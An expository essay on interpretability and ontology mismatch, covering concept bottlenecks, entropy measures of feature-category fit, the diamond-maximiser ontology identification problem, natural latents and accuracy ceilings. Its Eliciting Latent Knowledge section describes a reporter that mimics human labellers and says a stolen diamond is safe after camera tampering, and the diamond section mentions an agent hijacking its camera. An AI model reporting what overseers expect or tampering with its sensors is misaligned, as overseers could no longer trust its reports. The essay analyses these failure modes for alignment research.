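# When a model's features do not match human categories: the limits of training and mapping models onto human concepts

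## Concept-mapping objectives and the ways categories can fail to match

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms people can follow, how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Much of this work matches parts of the network to human concepts, such as a unit that responds to wheels or a direction that represents French text. This assumes that the network's categories roughly match people's. Sometimes they do, but training rewards whatever distinctions help the network predict, and these may not match any human concept.

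### Activations, features and ontologies

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron in the layer. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, often as a direction in this space. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) write the activations as a weighted sum, h = Σ fᵢwᵢ, where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its value for the given input. Their examples of features are "is written in French" and "mentions a dog". An ontology here is the set of distinctions a person or model uses to describe the world. A pilot who tells gliders from airliners has a finer ontology of aircraft than a toddler who calls both planes.

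A single neuron is the obvious place to look for a feature, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things people regard as unrelated. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, shows a well-known unit in an image classifier whose most stimulating images look like cat heads, car fronts or bee bodies, depending on how the search for them starts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. But *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that neurons also look polysemantic without superposition when the feature directions are not aligned with the neuron axes.

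Sparse autoencoders are the standard tool for analyzing a model's activations in units other than single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes a training loss with one term for the error in reconstructing the activations and a penalty that keeps most dictionary entries at zero on any given input. Neither term refers to human concepts, so the entries are candidate features that someone still has to interpret.

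### The general form of the objective

Many methods for tying features to human concepts fit one template, exactly or loosely:

L = L_task + λ · L_concept

L_task measures how badly the network performs its task. L_concept compares human labels with a readout of the activations, which is a function, often linear, that predicts which concepts apply. The weight λ sets how much task performance training may give up for a better match. Here, "concept-mapping objective" means any loss or fitting procedure that rewards such a match, and its "concept list" is the set of labelled human categories it uses as targets.

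Concept bottleneck models follow the template most literally. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one network to grade arthritis in knee X-rays using 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and another to identify 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Each network first predicts the listed concepts, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. A radiologist can therefore correct a predicted concept ("there is no bone spur") and see how the grade changes. When the concepts and the task are trained jointly, λ sets the weight on the concept loss. As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary training; as λ grows without limit, it becomes equivalent to fitting the concepts first and the task afterwards. Because the bird attributes were noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote for each species, so if more than half of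 the crows in the data had black wings, all crows were labelled as having black wings.

A different family of losses gives each concept its own axis in a layer. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replace a normalisation step in the network with two operations. Whitening centres and rescales the activations and removes the correlations between axes. A rotation then turns the space so that example images of each concept score as high as possible, on average, along that concept's axis. Because whitening makes the axes uncorrelated, two concepts that occur together in the data, such as beaks and feathers, cannot both match their axes exactly. Chen and colleagues also found that the axis for "airplane" in an early layer picked out white or silver objects on blue backgrounds, because the early layers could not represent anything as complex as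 an airplane.

Losses that match human similarity judgements do not require named concepts. People look at three images and pick the odd one out, which reveals the pair they find most alike. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) fits a linear map on top of a vision model so that the probabilities computed from its pairwise similarities come close to the human ones, then uses the adjusted model as a teacher for other networks. In place of L_task, the loss has a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which preserves most of what that model had already learned. The choice of images determines which categories the loss enforces. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) used random triplets, which people mostly sort by broad kind, so a triplet such as a dog,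 a hammer and a lemon provides some information about animals but almost none about dog breeds.

The remaining family of methods attaches labels to features after training. A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to read, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built a pipeline in which language models write and score the labels (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2024). *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a current version. One language model reads up to ten of the excerpts on which a feature fires most strongly, plus five from each quartile of its nonzero activations, and writes a description. Another model sees only the description and a new excerpt, and predicts whether the feature fires on it. This process is cheap. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse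 Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 for labelling and scoring 540 features.

It is easy to read too much into feature descriptions and their scores. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) argues that descriptions in ordinary language can be vague and inconsistent, and proposes a structured notation instead. More worryingly, Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which sparse autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points. A high score is evidence that a description fits a pattern of firing, but finding out whether the network uses that pattern requires an intervention.

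Bottlenecks, whitening and similarity losses change the representation to fit the categories, whereas labelling leaves the network unchanged and searches for a category that fits. A training loss can therefore remove a mismatch or merely hide it, while a label can only describe the feature well or badly. Labelling also imposes categories, because someone must first divide the network into nameable parts, and *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) argues that this division already introduces human-made boundaries.

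### Model concepts and human concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, use a simple picture that Been Kim had drawn some years before. M is the set of concepts a machine has, and H is the set humans have. M ∩ H holds the concepts both share, H − M holds human concepts the machine lacks, and M − H holds machine concepts no person has. Their candidate for M − H is whatever lay behind the 37th move of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players, and AlphaGo won the game. Hewitt and colleagues say only that the program "may have had" a general concept behind the move, which seems appropriately cautious.

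Freiesleben's test for membership in H, the set of human concepts, is broad. A concept qualifies if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. H therefore grows over time; "smartphone" was not in it a hundred years ago. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) observes that the boundary between human and model concepts is also blurred. If a researcher prompts a language model to score answers for quality, the resulting notion of "good" belongs partly to the model and partly to the people who trained and prompted it.

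Hewitt and colleagues describe probes, which are readouts fitted to a trained network for some named property, as tools for concepts in M ∩ H. Freiesleben likewise argues that a related technique, which finds a concept's direction from examples, cannot reveal which non-human concepts a model relies on, because someone would have to supply the examples. The same limitation applies to any concept-mapping objective with a fixed concept list, because every label on the list comes from H.

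But the picture is too coarse for the question of mismatch, because membership in a set is all or nothing. Suppose a network has one feature for birds on water and another for birds on land, and none for birds in general. Is "bird" in M? There is no good answer, and Hewitt and colleagues themselves expect that most concepts in the overlap would turn out, on careful inspection, to differ between people and machines. It is more useful to ask how a particular feature relates to a particular category, and four relations cover most of what can go wrong:

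- In a split, one human category corresponds to several model features, as with the birds on water and on land.
- In a merge, one model feature covers several human categories.
- In a partial overlap, a feature and a category share many cases, but neither contains the other.
- An unmatched feature is one that the model uses and for which nobody has found a human category.

A network merges two human categories when its own feature does not separate them. A polysemantic neuron can look like a merge without being one. If the network represents cats and cars as separate directions that share a neuron, its ontology includes both categories, and the researcher has looked at the wrong unit.

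### Fifty birds and fifty planes

A small example shows how to measure these relations. Take 100 photographs, 50 of birds and 50 of planes. Let C be the human category of a photograph and F the state of the model's features on it. The conditional entropy H(C|F) is the uncertainty about the category, in bits, that remains for someone who knows the feature:

H(C|F) = − Σ (n_cf / N) · log₂(n_cf / n_f)

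Here n_cf is the number of photographs with category c and feature state f, n_f is the number with feature state f, and N is 100. A value of 0 means the feature determines the category, while a value of 1 means the two categories are equally likely whatever the feature's state. Swapping the roles of C and F gives H(F|C), the uncertainty that remains about the feature given the category. A perfect match scores 0 on both.

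In the split case, one feature fires on 25 of the birds, another on the other 25, and a third on the planes. The feature that fired determines the category, so H(C|F) = 0. A plane can activate only one feature, but a bird could activate either of two equally likely features, so H(F|C) is half a bit. In the merge case, a single feature fires on all 100 photographs. It gives no information about the category, so H(C|F) = 1 bit, and it never varies, so H(F|C) = 0.

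In the partial overlap case, the feature fires on 40 of the 50 birds and 10 of the 50 planes. Whether the feature is on or off, one category has probability 0.8 and the other 0.2, so the remaining uncertainty about the category, H(C|F), is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits. The counts are symmetrical, so H(F|C) is also about 0.72 bits. The unmatched feature fires on 25 birds and 25 planes, so both entropies are 1 bit.

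| Relation | Feature fires on | Bits left about the category | Bits left about the feature | Bits shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 25 birds / 25 birds / 50 planes | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Merge | all 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial overlap | 40 birds, 10 planes | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Unmatched | 25 birds, 25 planes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The merged feature and the unmatched feature both share zero bits with the category, so telling them apart requires H(F|C), the uncertainty that remains about the feature once the category is known. This is zero for the merged feature, which never varies, and one bit for the unmatched feature, whose variation is unrelated to the difference between birds and planes. (A feature that fires on everything is an extreme case of merging. If 50 cats are added and the feature stays off for them, it shares 0.92 bits with the three categories but still does not separate birds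 from planes.) Researchers who evaluate clustering have long used both H(C|F) and H(F|C) for this reason. *Beyond instruction-conditioning, MoTE* (2025) credits Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007) with a score that combines homogeneity, 1 − H(C|F)/H(C), with completeness, 1 − H(F|C)/H(F). The split above has a homogeneity of 1 and a completeness of 0.67.

The measure ignores names, so a feature that fires on exactly the planes scores a perfect match even if somebody has labelled it "bird". *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives an example of a model whose "unum", Latin for one, corresponds to the user's "zero", and whose "nulla" corresponds to "one". The translation is consistent, but every name is wrong. The measure also considers only when a feature fires. To say that part of a network represents a concept, Freiesleben further requires that removing or altering that part remove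 or alter the concept's role in the prediction.

Researchers must choose how much overlap counts as a match. Network dissection, a 2017 method, compares the image regions where a unit is active with the regions that people have marked. It accepts a unit once the shared area reaches 4% of the combined area, a threshold Freiesleben finds surprisingly low. The partial overlap in the table scores 67% by the same ratio, counted in photographs, so it would pass easily even though one photograph in five is on the wrong side.

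### No word, no short description, no way to learn it

The unmatched feature in the example might track whether the photographer was shooting into the light. People already have a word for this, "backlit", so the feature would be unmatched only because the two-entry list didn't include it. Claims that a model uses concepts humans lack often conflate several things that sound similar but are very different.

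One way categories can fail to match is that a language has no word for a concept. This is common and mostly harmless. English has no everyday word for the day after tomorrow, for example, so speakers use the phrase. Hewitt and colleagues mention the Dutch "gezelligheid" and the Korean "jeong", which take a sentence or two to explain in English. They think the lack of a concise word is still a problem, because a long explanation can't be combined with other words the way a single word can, so they propose coining new words for machine concepts.

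A stronger claim is that a concept has no short description. Hewitt and colleagues allow that any concept may have a natural-language description, though it could be long and cumbersome. But people can still learn a concept without a description. Few could describe a friend's face well enough for a stranger to find it in a crowd, yet people learn faces by looking at them.

The strongest claim is that people could not learn the concept at all, whether from words or from examples. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) describes a rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and" that is well defined but that no human can meaningfully process. Whether a concept can be learned depends heavily on the learner. Hewitt and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone just beyond what a learner can do alone. A chess concept within a grandmaster's zone may be far outside a beginner's.

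The claims need different kinds of evidence. A dictionary can settle whether a word exists. Finding out whether a short description exists requires a search, and a failed search proves little because a later one with a better describer or a longer word limit may succeed. A low score from an automated labelling pipeline is a failed search of this kind. Only trying to teach people a concept directly tests whether they can learn it, and if they fail, the teaching may be at fault.

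### What a concept loss responds to

The table also gives a first idea of what L_concept can do about each mismatch. Suppose L_concept is the usual cross-entropy loss, measured in bits, and the readout can be arbitrarily flexible. With the features held fixed, the lowest possible loss on the 100 photographs is exactly H(C|F), so the other column of the table has no effect on it.

For the split, the loss is therefore already zero. The readout adds up the two bird features and outputs "bird", so a user who sees only the readout will not know that the network still distinguishes two sorts of bird. The merge and the unmatched feature each give a loss of one bit, and in both cases training can reduce it by building a new bird feature. The unmatched feature can then remain, because L_concept does not penalise it. The partial overlap gives a loss of 0.72 bits, which training can reduce either by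 correcting the 20 misplaced photographs or by leaving the feature alone and building a better one alongside it.

A strict bottleneck is more restrictive because only the predicted values of the listed concepts reach the answer. The answer therefore can't reflect the distinction between the two sorts of bird, unless the exact decimals of those values encode it. Losing the distinction raises L_task only if the task needs it, in which case λ determines whether training favors the task or the match to the listed concepts.

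To evaluate any concept-mapping objective, we need to know which of these mismatches it repairs, which it only hides from the user, and how much accuracy or capability the model loses in the repair. Unmatched features are a harder problem because L_concept requires a human label for comparison, and nobody can write one for a concept that no human has.

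## The ontology identification problem and proposals for translating between ontologies

Researchers who study the goals of artificial agents also encounter mismatched ontologies. They use the term "ontology identification problem" for the problem of finding something people care about inside a model that divides up the world differently. Defining a goal and assigning a label both require a function from the model's internal states to a human category. The researchers studying goals ask what would make one such function right and another wrong, which a training loss does not address.

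### An agent told to make diamond

The standard example comes from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment. In it, an agent with unlimited computing power has the single goal of turning as much matter as possible into diamond. The goal is deliberately simple. Diamond is carbon in which each atom has covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms, so in principle anyone could count those atoms, whereas nobody can define happiness exactly.

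Suppose the programmers know chemistry but not nuclear physics. The agent's world-model is a long list of atoms, in which a carbon atom is a token of type 6 followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. The programmers write the goal as a count of the type-6 tokens bound to exactly four other type-6 tokens. This works until the agent learns about nuclei and quantum fields and adopts a model with no type-6 tokens. The count is then the same for every plan, so the goal favours none of them. The common-sense response is for the agent to conclude that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along, and to keep pursuing the same goal. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding but offers no formula for it.

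Forbidding the agent from changing its ontology does not solve the problem. An agent that can only consider universes of classical atoms still has to explain the results of quantum experiments. The simplest explanation left to it is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. It would then try to maximise diamond in the universe outside the simulation, and it is hard to predict how it would act. Defining diamond by how it looks on camera is no better, because the agent could take over the camera and show itself pictures of diamond.

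The definition of diamond is precise only if we take its terms as given, and the programmers still have to find "carbon atom" and "bound" in the agent's model. They may be unable to because they don't know what diamond ultimately consists of, or because they know exactly what it consists of but not how the agent represents it.

New distinctions also create cases the definition never addressed. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. Nobody could ask whether carbon-14 diamond counts as diamond until people knew about neutrons, and the answer depends on what the diamond is for. A buyer who wants a hard cutting edge may not care, but one who wants to wear the diamond may object to the radioactivity.

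For interpretability, the most important problem is the unknown representation. A researcher labelling a network's features knows what a diamond is but not where to find it in the activations. Arbital predicts that this difficulty will arise early, since an agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers that they are made of something unexpected. A readout fitted to one version of a network could likewise fail on the next, even though neither the world nor the human concept has changed. The carbon-14 example also applies to interpretability. The concept list doesn't distinguish the two kinds of carbon, which causes no trouble until someone needs to treat them differently.

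*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) argues that the name covers several problems of very different difficulty. The easiest is reduction, where the new terms can define the old category, as having six protons in the nucleus defines carbon. Translation is harder when many different arrangements realise one category, as coins and bank entries both realise money. Two ontologies may also be incommensurable, meaning that no exact translation exists. In other cases the level of detail stays the same but the context changes, as when pointing a finger is neutral in one culture and insulting in another. A perfect search for a human category in a network's activations would be certain to fail only in the incommensurable case.

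### Matching two models by how they behave

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a concrete method for small models. Each model has a finite set of hidden states. A matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving between any two states under action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The programmers wrote the agent's goal for its old model, but the agent now believes a new one. The method looks for two stochastic maps, φ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and ψ from old states to new ones.

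The idea is that two models of the same world should be able to stand in for each other. To predict what an action does in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model with φ, apply the action there and translate the result back with ψ. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about sensor readings. The maps are chosen to minimise the total disagreement:

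Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over starting states. The divergence measures how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another. Once φ is known, translating the goal only requires giving each new state the average value of the old states to which φ sends it.

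Suppose the agent believes a corridor has two cells, left and right, but it actually has three. The agent can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it steps into a wall. It is blindfolded, so the sensor terms drop out. In the old model, a step right always ends in the right cell, so the translated prediction is always ψ(right). In the new model, a step right ends in the middle cell if the agent starts in the left cell, and in the right cell otherwise. ψ(right) must therefore put weight on both cells, and minimising the full sum gives about 0.39 to the middle and 0.61 to the right. ψ(left) is the mirror image of ψ(right).

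We still have to determine what the middle cell corresponds to in the old model. Let m be the weight that φ gives to "left" for this cell. With ψ at its best values, m enters the sum only through −log(1 − 0.61m) − log(1 − 0.61(1 − m)), which is smallest when m is one half.

| New cell | Weight on old left | Weight on old right | Value if the goal was "be in the right cell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
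| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The half value that the method assigns to the middle cell is arbitrary. If the programmers wanted the agent in the right cell so that it could reach a switch on the right wall, the middle cell is worth nothing. If they wanted it away from a draught at the left wall, the middle cell is as good as the right. The method gives the same answer in both cases because the half comes from the corridor's mirror symmetry, and neither model includes the reason for the goal. A small asymmetry in how the agent moves would shift the middle cell's value even if the programmers' reasons stayed the same. The translation also loses information, since mapping the middle cell to the old model and back returns the middle cell only 39% of the time.

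In De Blanc's own example, an agent's ontology changes from four cells to five, and the agent can see when it is at either end. The best of ten searches from random starting points matched the old ends to the new ones almost perfectly. The goal of standing at the right end therefore carried over, since that state had a clear counterpart. The new middle cell split 0.503 to 0.496 between two old cells, and mapping it to the old ontology and back returned it to itself with probability 0.276. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the new middle cell would have earned about half credit.

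De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies. It also requires a human ontology written out as a predictive model, which interpretability researchers rarely have. A concept list records which photographs show birds, but not what birds do next. That extra information would help, because a feature that predicts the same consequences as a human category matches it better than one that only fires on the same photographs. But the corridor example shows that even complete agreement about dynamics can't settle a borderline case.

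### Human labels fit two different readouts

Concept-mapping objectives rely on labels, which have their own problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that operates a vault that holds a diamond. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts the footage that will follow. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted footage would still look fine. To catch this, the developers attach a reporter, a readout that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "is the diamond in the vault?" They train the reporter on human answers to simple cases, and its training loss is an L_concept.

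Two very different reporters do well at this. One is a direct translator. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. The other is a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude. When people can see what is going on, the two reporters give the same answers and so have the same loss. But if a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera in a way no viewer could notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still in the vault.

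Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse because training to match them then favours the simulator. If people get 20 of 1,000 training cases wrong, the translator's answers will differ from 20 labels, while a perfect simulator's will match them all. The problem also arises outside the vault example. With the majority-vote labels in Koh and colleagues' bird data, a network that recognises the species and then gives that species' usual label will match the labels better than one that examines the wings.

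More careful labelling helps only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues consider having the person who planned the tampering supply the labels, and giving labellers AI assistants to improve their understanding. Both produce correct labels for harder cases, but a reporter can simulate the better-informed labeller, and it will still fail on tricks that no labeller understands. They also consider having people adopt the best predictive model that a search can find. In the worst case, that model has no "diamond" in it, and people can use it to label only the footage.

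The labels can't separate the two reporters, so something else in the objective has to. Penalising complexity may favour the translator, which needs only a dictionary, over the simulator, which must contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary grows with the predictor and the model of human reasoning does not, so for a large enough predictor the penalty can favour the simulator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers another option, rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter can also satisfy this by using the internal state as a random seed to pick some world consistent with the footage.

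These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible situation in which a method fails, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find. Which one it finds may hardly matter for wheels and beaks, which labellers nearly always label correctly, but it matters when the model tracks something better than its labellers do. In that case, a low concept loss on human labels is weak evidence that the readout expresses the model's own information, and an unmatched feature can have no effect on the readout.

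### When translation must be possible

Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, which fit no neat scheme of higher-level and lower-level descriptions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) reply optimistically in *Natural Latents*, looking for conditions under which no such mismatch could arise, however strange the other mind's concepts are.

Their setup has two agents, Alice and Bob, and two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observables with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity in its own model. The argument uses these conditions:

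- Agreement: Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: given an agent's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the latent accounts for everything that one part reveals about the other.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Alice's latent, and so is X₂ alone.

Both latents must satisfy mediation, but only Alice's has to satisfy redundancy. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is roughly a natural latent. Measuring either of two distant regions gives the temperature, and once it is known, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region gives almost no information about the motion in the other.

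If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's. Bob's latent makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so it must determine anything that can be read from either part alone, as Alice's latent can. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since conditioning on X₁ trivially makes X₁ and X₂ independent, or he could use X₂. Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

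The result tolerates small failures of mediation and redundancy. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most ε₁ + 2ε₂. In a worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so ε₁ is zero. Seeing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about the majority side in the first. The coin's bias must therefore determine the majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

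Now let Alice be a person with a concept C, and let Bob be a network with features F. The theorem bounds H(C|F), the uncertainty about the concept that remains once the features are known. If "bird" is a natural latent over two parts of the world, and the network's features account for everything the parts share, then some function of those features gives "bird". The other entropy, H(F|C), can be arbitrarily large, so the network may still split birds into many kinds. It is zero only if the network's latent is natural too, in which case each latent determines the other. For a model feature that people lack, the roles swap. People are guaranteed to be able to express it only if the feature is natural and their own concepts account for everything the parts share.

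The theorem establishes only that the information is present. It doesn't identify the translation function, show that the function is short, or show that the network uses the category in its own computation. Since Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent, "translatable" includes the case where the network has merely copied its input and the translation consists of recognising birds from pixels. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

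A trained network can also fail the conditions. Mediation applies to everything the network uses to connect the two parts of the world, so a single entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary will rarely satisfy it. Redundancy rules out concepts that depend on one detail, such as sarcasm that comes only from a text's last word. A natural latent doesn't always exist, either. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from each part separately and the parts are independent once it is known. Two photographs of the same bird share its species, but they may also share the lighting and a torn feather, so knowing the species would not be enough to make them independent.

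Agreement is the most fragile condition. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of one in 2⁵⁰. The divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, yet the first agent's natural latent is the entire million-bit message and the second agent's is empty. A sensible objection in the comments is that these two agents have radically different views of the channel, and people and language models may not differ in this way. A later addition to the post recovers a bound for one way of constructing the latents, but the bound weakens as the number of variables grows.

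A network built to predict something better than people can will not match their predictions exactly in that domain. The theorem may still apply to other observables on which the network and people agree, so it is more useful for everyday objects than for protein folding or Go. The theorems also cover only latents that the observables determine at least approximately. The post announcing *Natural Latents* claimed to prove that this restriction loses no generality compared with allowing looser, partly random latents, but an update withdrew the proof.

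Translation may still work in practice. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* grants that a network's ontology could in principle be totally different from a human's, with no faithful mapping between the two, but expects otherwise because interpretability tools keep finding recognisable structure. Evidence that separately trained networks converge on similar representations supports this expectation. But it is still an uncertain prediction about what networks happen to learn, and the theorem can't guarantee it.

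### Would automatic identification prove too much?

Even if a correct translation exists, a program still has to find it. One response to Christiano and colleagues is that no program could do so reliably from a limited set of human labels, because a program that could would be implausibly powerful.

The argument starts with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and a set of easy cases that people answer perfectly. An automated ontology identifier receives labels for the easy cases and a predictor whose internal computation contains enough information to answer some harder ones. It must return a reporter that answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set and never answers yes when the truth is no. The reporter may wrongly answer no.

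A program that meets both demands can build on its own answers. Any new yes is certain to be correct, so it can be added to the training data. Running the identifier again with a new predictor then extends the answers further. The combined reporter answers yes whenever any of its parts does, and it remains safe because every part is safe. If a suitable predictor is always available, the process can stop only when no cases are left, and the reporter then answers every case correctly. A finite set of easy labels would then have fixed the meaning of "the diamond is in the vault" in every possible situation.

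The argument's proponents find this hard to believe, because extending a concept to strange cases depends on what people value. They imagine surgery that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog starves because its body can't use ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond, however, is still a good diamond. To extend "diamond in the vault" to mirror images but not "healthy dog", a program would need information about what people want from dogs and diamonds, and the labels contained none. The proponents admit that they have found no formal contradiction and have not shown that the repeated process converges.

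Commenters dispute the step from easy cases to all cases. One points out that a reporter can call a case ambiguous, and a planner can stick to plans under which the diamond is clearly safe. Another argues that the set of cases starts with those in which the question has an objective answer and later includes cases in which the words have lost their meaning. The assumption that a suitable predictor always exists grows stronger as the set grows, so an absurd conclusion about the larger set may only show that the assumption was false. A third suggests that some extensions, such as adding the logical consequences of the labelled cases, are safe on weak assumptions, and that the process could stop there. The proponents answer that knowing where to stop also requires knowing what people value, since a program would have to accept a rotated dog and refuse a mirrored one.

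The replies are enough to defeat a general claim of impossibility. Many questions have objective answers even in cases that people can't check, and the argument doesn't rule out a program that answers those questions and declines the rest. But an ordinary concept loss includes no option to decline. It fits a readout to the labelled cases, and that readout will give some value for carbon-14 diamond even if nobody has decided whether it counts as diamond.

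## What can be proved about training on a fixed concept list

Some limits of a concept-mapping objective follow from its concept list, so researchers can work them out before training a network. The simplest of these limits is a ceiling on accuracy.

### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose a model has to predict an answer Y and receives only the values of the listed concepts, C. Two inputs with the same concept values look identical to it, so it must treat them alike. Its best strategy is to choose the most common answer for each combination of values, which gives an accuracy of

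Σ_c P(c) · max_y P(y|c)

More data, a larger network or longer training can't raise this number.

In the earlier example of a split, the 100 photographs show 25 birds on water, 25 birds on land and 50 planes, and the list contains only "bird" and "plane". If the task is to find the animals that lay eggs, the list is enough and the ceiling on accuracy is 100%. If the task is to find the birds on water, the model has to treat all 50 birds alike. It can get every plane right but only half of the birds, so the ceiling is 75%.

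The list therefore doesn't reduce accuracy when the rest of the input adds no information about the answer, or when the omitted details change the odds but not the most likely answer. If 90% of the birds on water and 70% of the birds on land are migratory, a model that guesses "migratory" for every bird loses no accuracy by ignoring where the bird is.

Information theory gives a looser version of the ceiling that is often easier to estimate. In the task of finding birds on water, the listed concepts leave H(Y|C) = 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the answer. Fano's inequality implies that the best predictor then errs at least 11% of the time, and the Hellman-Raviv inequality implies that it errs at most 25% of the time, which is the actual error rate here. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the second inequality to justify training a bottleneck so that every initial stretch of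 its concept list carries as much information about the answer as possible. It claims that the bound on the error then tightens each time a person corrects another concept. This doesn't guarantee that the error falls, because the error can rise while staying below a falling upper bound.

### What an omitted concept does to the ceiling

An omitted concept may be related to the listed ones, which can then partly stand in for it. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, derive an exact ceiling for a simple model of this situation. All concepts, known and unknown, follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A task score is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ², and the correct answer is "yes" when the score is above zero. The best classifier that sees only the known concepts then has accuracy

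½ + (1/π) · arctan √[(T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃) / (T₄ + σ²)]

The four terms divide up the sources of variation in the task score:

- T₁ is the signal in the known concepts, meaning the variation they produce through their own weights.
- T₂ is the interaction with the unknown concepts. It is positive when the known and unknown concepts tend to push the score the same way, and negative when they tend to cancel.
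- T₃ is the recoverable unknown signal, the variation from unknown concepts that the known ones predict.
- T₄ is the unrecoverable unknown signal, which the known concepts can't predict at all.

Suppose a runner qualifies for a race if speed plus stamina is above zero, with each measured from the average. The concept list includes speed but not stamina. Speed has a variance of 1, as does the part of stamina that is independent of speed, and there is no noise. If c is the covariance between speed and stamina, then T₁ = 1, T₂ = c, T₃ = c² and T₄ = 1, so the ceiling simplifies to ½ + arctan(|1 + c|)/π.

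| Covariance c | T₁ | 2T₂ | T₃ | T₄ | Best accuracy from speed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 81% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| −0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.25 | 1 | 65% |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| −2 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 1 | 75% |

A model that sees both concepts scores 100% in every row, so the differences come entirely from leaving out stamina. With zero covariance, a guess based on speed fails only when stamina has the opposite sign and a larger magnitude. The signs differ half the time, and stamina is larger in half of those cases, so the guess is right 75% of the time. Speed is a better guide when fast runners also tend to have stamina, and a worse one when they tend to lack it.

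At a covariance of −1, each extra unit of speed comes with one unit less stamina on average, so knowing a runner's speed doesn't help predict whether they qualify. Parisini and colleagues describe a negative interaction as reducing accuracy, but the last row shows that this holds only up to a point. At −2, slow runners are more likely to qualify, and a classifier can reach 75% accuracy again by predicting that slow runners qualify and fast ones don't.

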